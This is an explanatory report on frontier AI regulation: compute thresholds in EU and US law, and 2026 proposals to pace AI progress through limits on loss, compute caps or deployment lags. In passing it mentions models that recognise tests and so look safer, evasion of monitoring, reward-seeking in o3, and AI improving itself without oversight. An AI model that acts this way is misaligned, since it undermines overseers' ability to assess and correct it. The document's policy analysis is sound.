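Legislators chose compute largely because a company plans the size of a training run in advance, so it knows before starting whether the law will apply. Benchmark scores aren't available until the model exists. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold is dangerous, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The revenue test in the American laws spares universities and small firms, but the laws don't cover a rich company whose models all stay under 10^26 FLOP.

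### How a fixed threshold wears out

A threshold set in FLOP stays fixed while developers get more capability from each FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, 10^26 FLOP will provide 27 times as much effective compute after three years, and a developer will be able to match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. These figures depend heavily on the assumed yearly gain, for which published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold.

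| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Compute that then matches today's 10^26 FLOP model | H100 chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7,800 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10^23 | 32 |

The last column shows that the model also becomes easier to hide. Inspectors would probably find 32,000 chips but could easily overlook 1,200 in an ordinary data centre. The bottom row likely exaggerates the problem, because many improvements in method help less in small runs.

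Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a low exam score fell 50-fold. The same fall would reduce a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^24. But because the score was low and part of the fall came from distillation, the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities may not fall at the same rate. A regulator who looks only at a distilled model's own training will also miss the compute used to train its teacher.

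Growth in spending also undermines a fixed threshold, because it pushes more models above it. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only one or two known models exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30. A law meant for a few exceptional models gradually comes to cover many ordinary ones, while newer models with the abilities that first worried legislators fall below the threshold. Changing the number can't fix both problems, because regulators have to raise it to follow the frontier and lower it to keep covering a given level of danger. The Commission can amend its figure, and California's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027.

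A count of pretraining alone would be even worse, because it leaves out RL, but the statutes count more than that. The EU's count also covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and California's explicitly covers RL. However, no training threshold covers inference. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about one seven-millionth of California's threshold, but it might be enough for the model to succeed at a task it would otherwise fail, such as finding a flaw in software. The thousands of experiments behind a new training method don't count towards the final model's total either.

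McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each. If those figures include everything the law counts, some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside the American definition of a frontier model. A developer that has ever exceeded the threshold still keeps some duties. But legislators meant the threshold to cover frontier models, so it should be clear whether those models exceed it.

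### The call to slow down

By autumn 2026, the leaders of the largest companies were discussing measures stronger than reporting duties. On 6 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki thought no company should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI had announced that day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of its human staff.

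About a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He had long argued that a careful company could succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety. In the essay he says this is no longer enough, because safety work needs time to catch up. One reason is that AI had been advancing at a drastic pace since about the summer. He expects that progress would still seem fast, and he doesn't ask for a halt. He also takes the harm of delay seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

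According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's call to go slower. But such an agreement needs a way to measure pace, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, notes that Amodei's call did not specify one. Training compute was the obvious candidate, but it had become a poor measure.

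### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss curve, Pachocki suggests measuring the pace by loss. Developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Developers could then go on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

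*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's code reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well in that range, and models to recognise tests more often. He therefore wants developers to agree beforehand on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety arguments.

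The range is a forecast of when trouble might start, not a proposed limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. There may not be long to decide. OpenAI's newest models are already below 0.80. At METR's estimate of the recent rate of decline, 0.156 a year, loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in less than eight months. At the rate before 2026, that would have taken four and a half years. At a loss of 0.69, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 50 percent, compared with 45 percent at 0.80, so an outsider couldn't tell from the loss alone that something important was about to happen.

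Pachocki prefers loss mainly because it reflects progress from any source. Suppose better methods make training 27 times as efficient. By the 2022 formula, with compute split well between model size and data, the same number of FLOP then yields a model with about 40 percent less reducible loss. A company can therefore train a better model every year while staying within a limit on compute, whereas a limit on loss lets it use better methods only to reach the same loss with less compute.

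The difference could be large. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. That share would presumably grow if AI systems took over more of the research, which is what worries Pachocki. In a December interview quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki says that a model might soon produce a series of advances in pretraining without automating the whole development process. Such advances would show up in the next model's loss whether people or AI systems had made them.

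He concedes several difficulties. Companies can't easily compare their losses. Loss is also only distantly related to the questions evaluators can act on, such as whether a model can break into a bank, and it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text, so it's hard to say how big a step a limit allows. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the reducible loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30.

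### Tokenizers and the same bar for everyone

Within hours, Davidmanheim pointed out on the forum LessWrong that losses are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If Anthropic used 25 percent more tokens, an Anthropic model that matched an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.75 would have a loss of 0.60. With a limit of 0.70, Anthropic would have to stop and OpenAI could carry on, although their models would be equally good at predicting text. The published figures are even harder to compare, because each company also used its own code.

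In principle, evaluators can fix this easily by dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and measuring every model on the same text. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. Three people defending OpenAI's post replied to Davidmanheim that it made no specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. Davidmanheim accepts that the proposal leaves room for the adjustment, but part of the complaint is that a good-faith offer of a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why the rule would be unfair to them.

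Mowshowitz thinks that until a shared measurement of loss exists, the relative change in loss between a company's successive models is useful enough, and he called on every leading developer to publish it. Those figures would be sufficient for a different commitment, in which each company promises not to lower loss by more than a set amount from its own last model. This commitment would favour whichever company was ahead when it was made.

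### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz had also complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but had never named a concrete alternative. Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan published the company's own loss curve. He writes that because alignment is so uncertain, people must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and he judges loss by how well it would help prevent this. He thinks loss is a far better measure of capability than total training compute, but it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

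Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. If the industry had agreed in mid-2024 not to train models below a loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's code, the agreement would have permitted o1 and o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, the least capable of the three. It also would not have affected the acceleration in capabilities progress then under way, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024 and puts at 90 percent.

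A developer can also make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. oaoage reports that the way a company arranges its training, or even the format of the evaluation, can change the measured loss. A company under a limit gains by looking bad, and nobody can tell from a poor score whether the model is really poor. The usual worry about tests is the reverse, that a company will look better than it is, so it has to keep the test text out of its training data for a good score to be believed. Kaplan admits that developers could manipulate scores on a capability index too, but at greater cost. The cost is presumably greater because a model that does badly on useful tasks is worth less to customers, who don't buy a base model for its loss.

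Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. He supports this with alignment measurements that he calls suggestive. Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but thinks Kaplan trusts these measurements too much, since more RL can damage alignment even when the scores improve. The reward-seeking in o3 also suggests that more RL is dangerous, though that evidence comes from a single run. Scaling up pretraining has its own safety drawback, because it makes the chain of thought less useful to monitors. Nobody has compared how much each approach harms safety for the same gain in ability.

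Anthropic's proposal, as oaoage summarises it, would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The company also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures cover RL, and the measure of evasion is much closer than loss to what people fear. But each is harder to measure precisely. Models that recognise tests could make the first two look better than they are. The third is imprecise even with good access, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, and a company accused of breaking a limit could argue for months about such an estimate. Lorica likewise wants people to watch how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving, but suggests these as things to follow in 2027, not as the basis for a rule.

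Loss and Anthropic's measures fail in different ways, so a limit that applied when either crossed its threshold would be harder to evade than one based on either alone. Pachocki's wording and Kaplan's reply are both compatible with such a limit.

### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Ivanov concludes from the rate at which open models improve at a fixed loss that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. At the central estimate of 52 percent of normal speed, models under a cap would take about 23 months to make the gains they would otherwise make in a year. The ends of the 95 percent interval give 16 and 34 months.

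For the leading closed models, progress under the cap could be faster or slower than in the data. With pretraining closed off, companies would move staff and chips into RL, which would speed up progress. But the models in the data were built while base models kept improving, and RL may run out of knowledge to draw on if they stop. Larsen and colleagues lean towards expecting faster progress. They find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the cap.

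A temporary cap also stores up progress. If methods became three times as efficient each year and compute grew fivefold, a company that came out of a two-year cap would have 225 times as much effective compute available for its next base model. Larsen and colleagues call such a reserve an overhang. Anyone who breaks the agreement or steals the methods can use it at once. If gw is right about why OpenAI's loss fell so sharply in 2026, the drop was a small example of this.

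A cap can still be worthwhile if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that such a cap is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Two years might be enough to invent a better monitor. Companies could also lift the cap in small steps, or never fully lift it. The overhang would do less harm under Pachocki's proposal than under a cap on all capabilities, because later stages of training would continue to advance in the meantime, leaving less to catch up on.

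Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Davidmanheim that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, a problem that time alone doesn't solve. To use a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as the milestone, companies would have to agree on how reliable it must be and who decides whether it has passed. If they can't, the milestone will become either a permanent ban or a formality.

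### Other ways of pacing

Larsen and colleagues would welcome a simple version of the cap, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least the next few months. They prefer other ways of slowing down. One would limit the compute that companies use to improve their models. Another, a deployment lag, would make companies wait before putting a new model to use. Each could also lead to a sudden jump when the rule ends.

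| Rule | What it restricts | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on loss | Training a better predictor | Better training methods |
| Cap on compute for capabilities work | The share of chips used to improve models | Chips that a company could switch back |
| Deployment lag | Use of a newly trained model | Finished models that nobody is using yet |

Like the legal thresholds, the cap on compute for capabilities work measures compute, the easiest input to count. A legal threshold adds up the FLOP behind one model, while the cap would also cover a company's experiments, RL and failed runs, so the company couldn't evade it by splitting the work into smaller runs. The cap should also slow the discovery of better methods, which takes a lot of experimental compute and which a cap on loss doesn't restrict. Stein-Perlman prefers the compute cap for much the same reason and ranks deployment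 lags second.

Its weakness is that counting chips doesn't reveal what a company uses them for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies couldn't escape by renaming their projects. They exempt some kinds of work, because counting everything an AI company does would penalize safety research and discourage giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information. They treat doubtful cases as capabilities work. They also ignore activities that use little compute, which is sensible but assumes that good ideas need many chips. A researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard without using any, and only the test of that idea would count as a capabilities activity.

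Mowshowitz also discusses Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a company should have to release a model to the public before using it for its own AI research. This rule would prevent a company from secretly pulling ahead with unreleased models. Mowshowitz sympathises with the aim but fears perverse incentives. One possible incentive would be for a company in a hurry to use a model internally to release it before checking it properly.

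All these rules need someone inside the companies who can check what the companies report. Larsen and colleagues worry less about obvious cheating, such as the model that never writes the letter Z, than about unclear cases. A company might change its tokenizer for ordinary engineering reasons, or train its model to predict several tokens at once, and the loss could get worse without anyone intending a trick. Auditors would have to read the training code and data. They might also train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appeared. Pachocki doesn't say in the post who would do these checks.

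Some of the necessary tools are beginning to exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. A cap on capabilities work would need the last of these measurements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators access like that of employees as the first step in the companies' plans for pacing. Apollo warns that these evaluators may achieve little if companies give them too few resources or ignore their findings when making decisions.

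Karpf objects to the whole arrangement because he thinks companies should not police themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to want outside oversight, but a weaker reason to suspect a common limit on loss, which would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up. Freezing each company's share of the world's chips would protect the leader much more. In November, Amodei (2026) moved some way towards Karpf's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.
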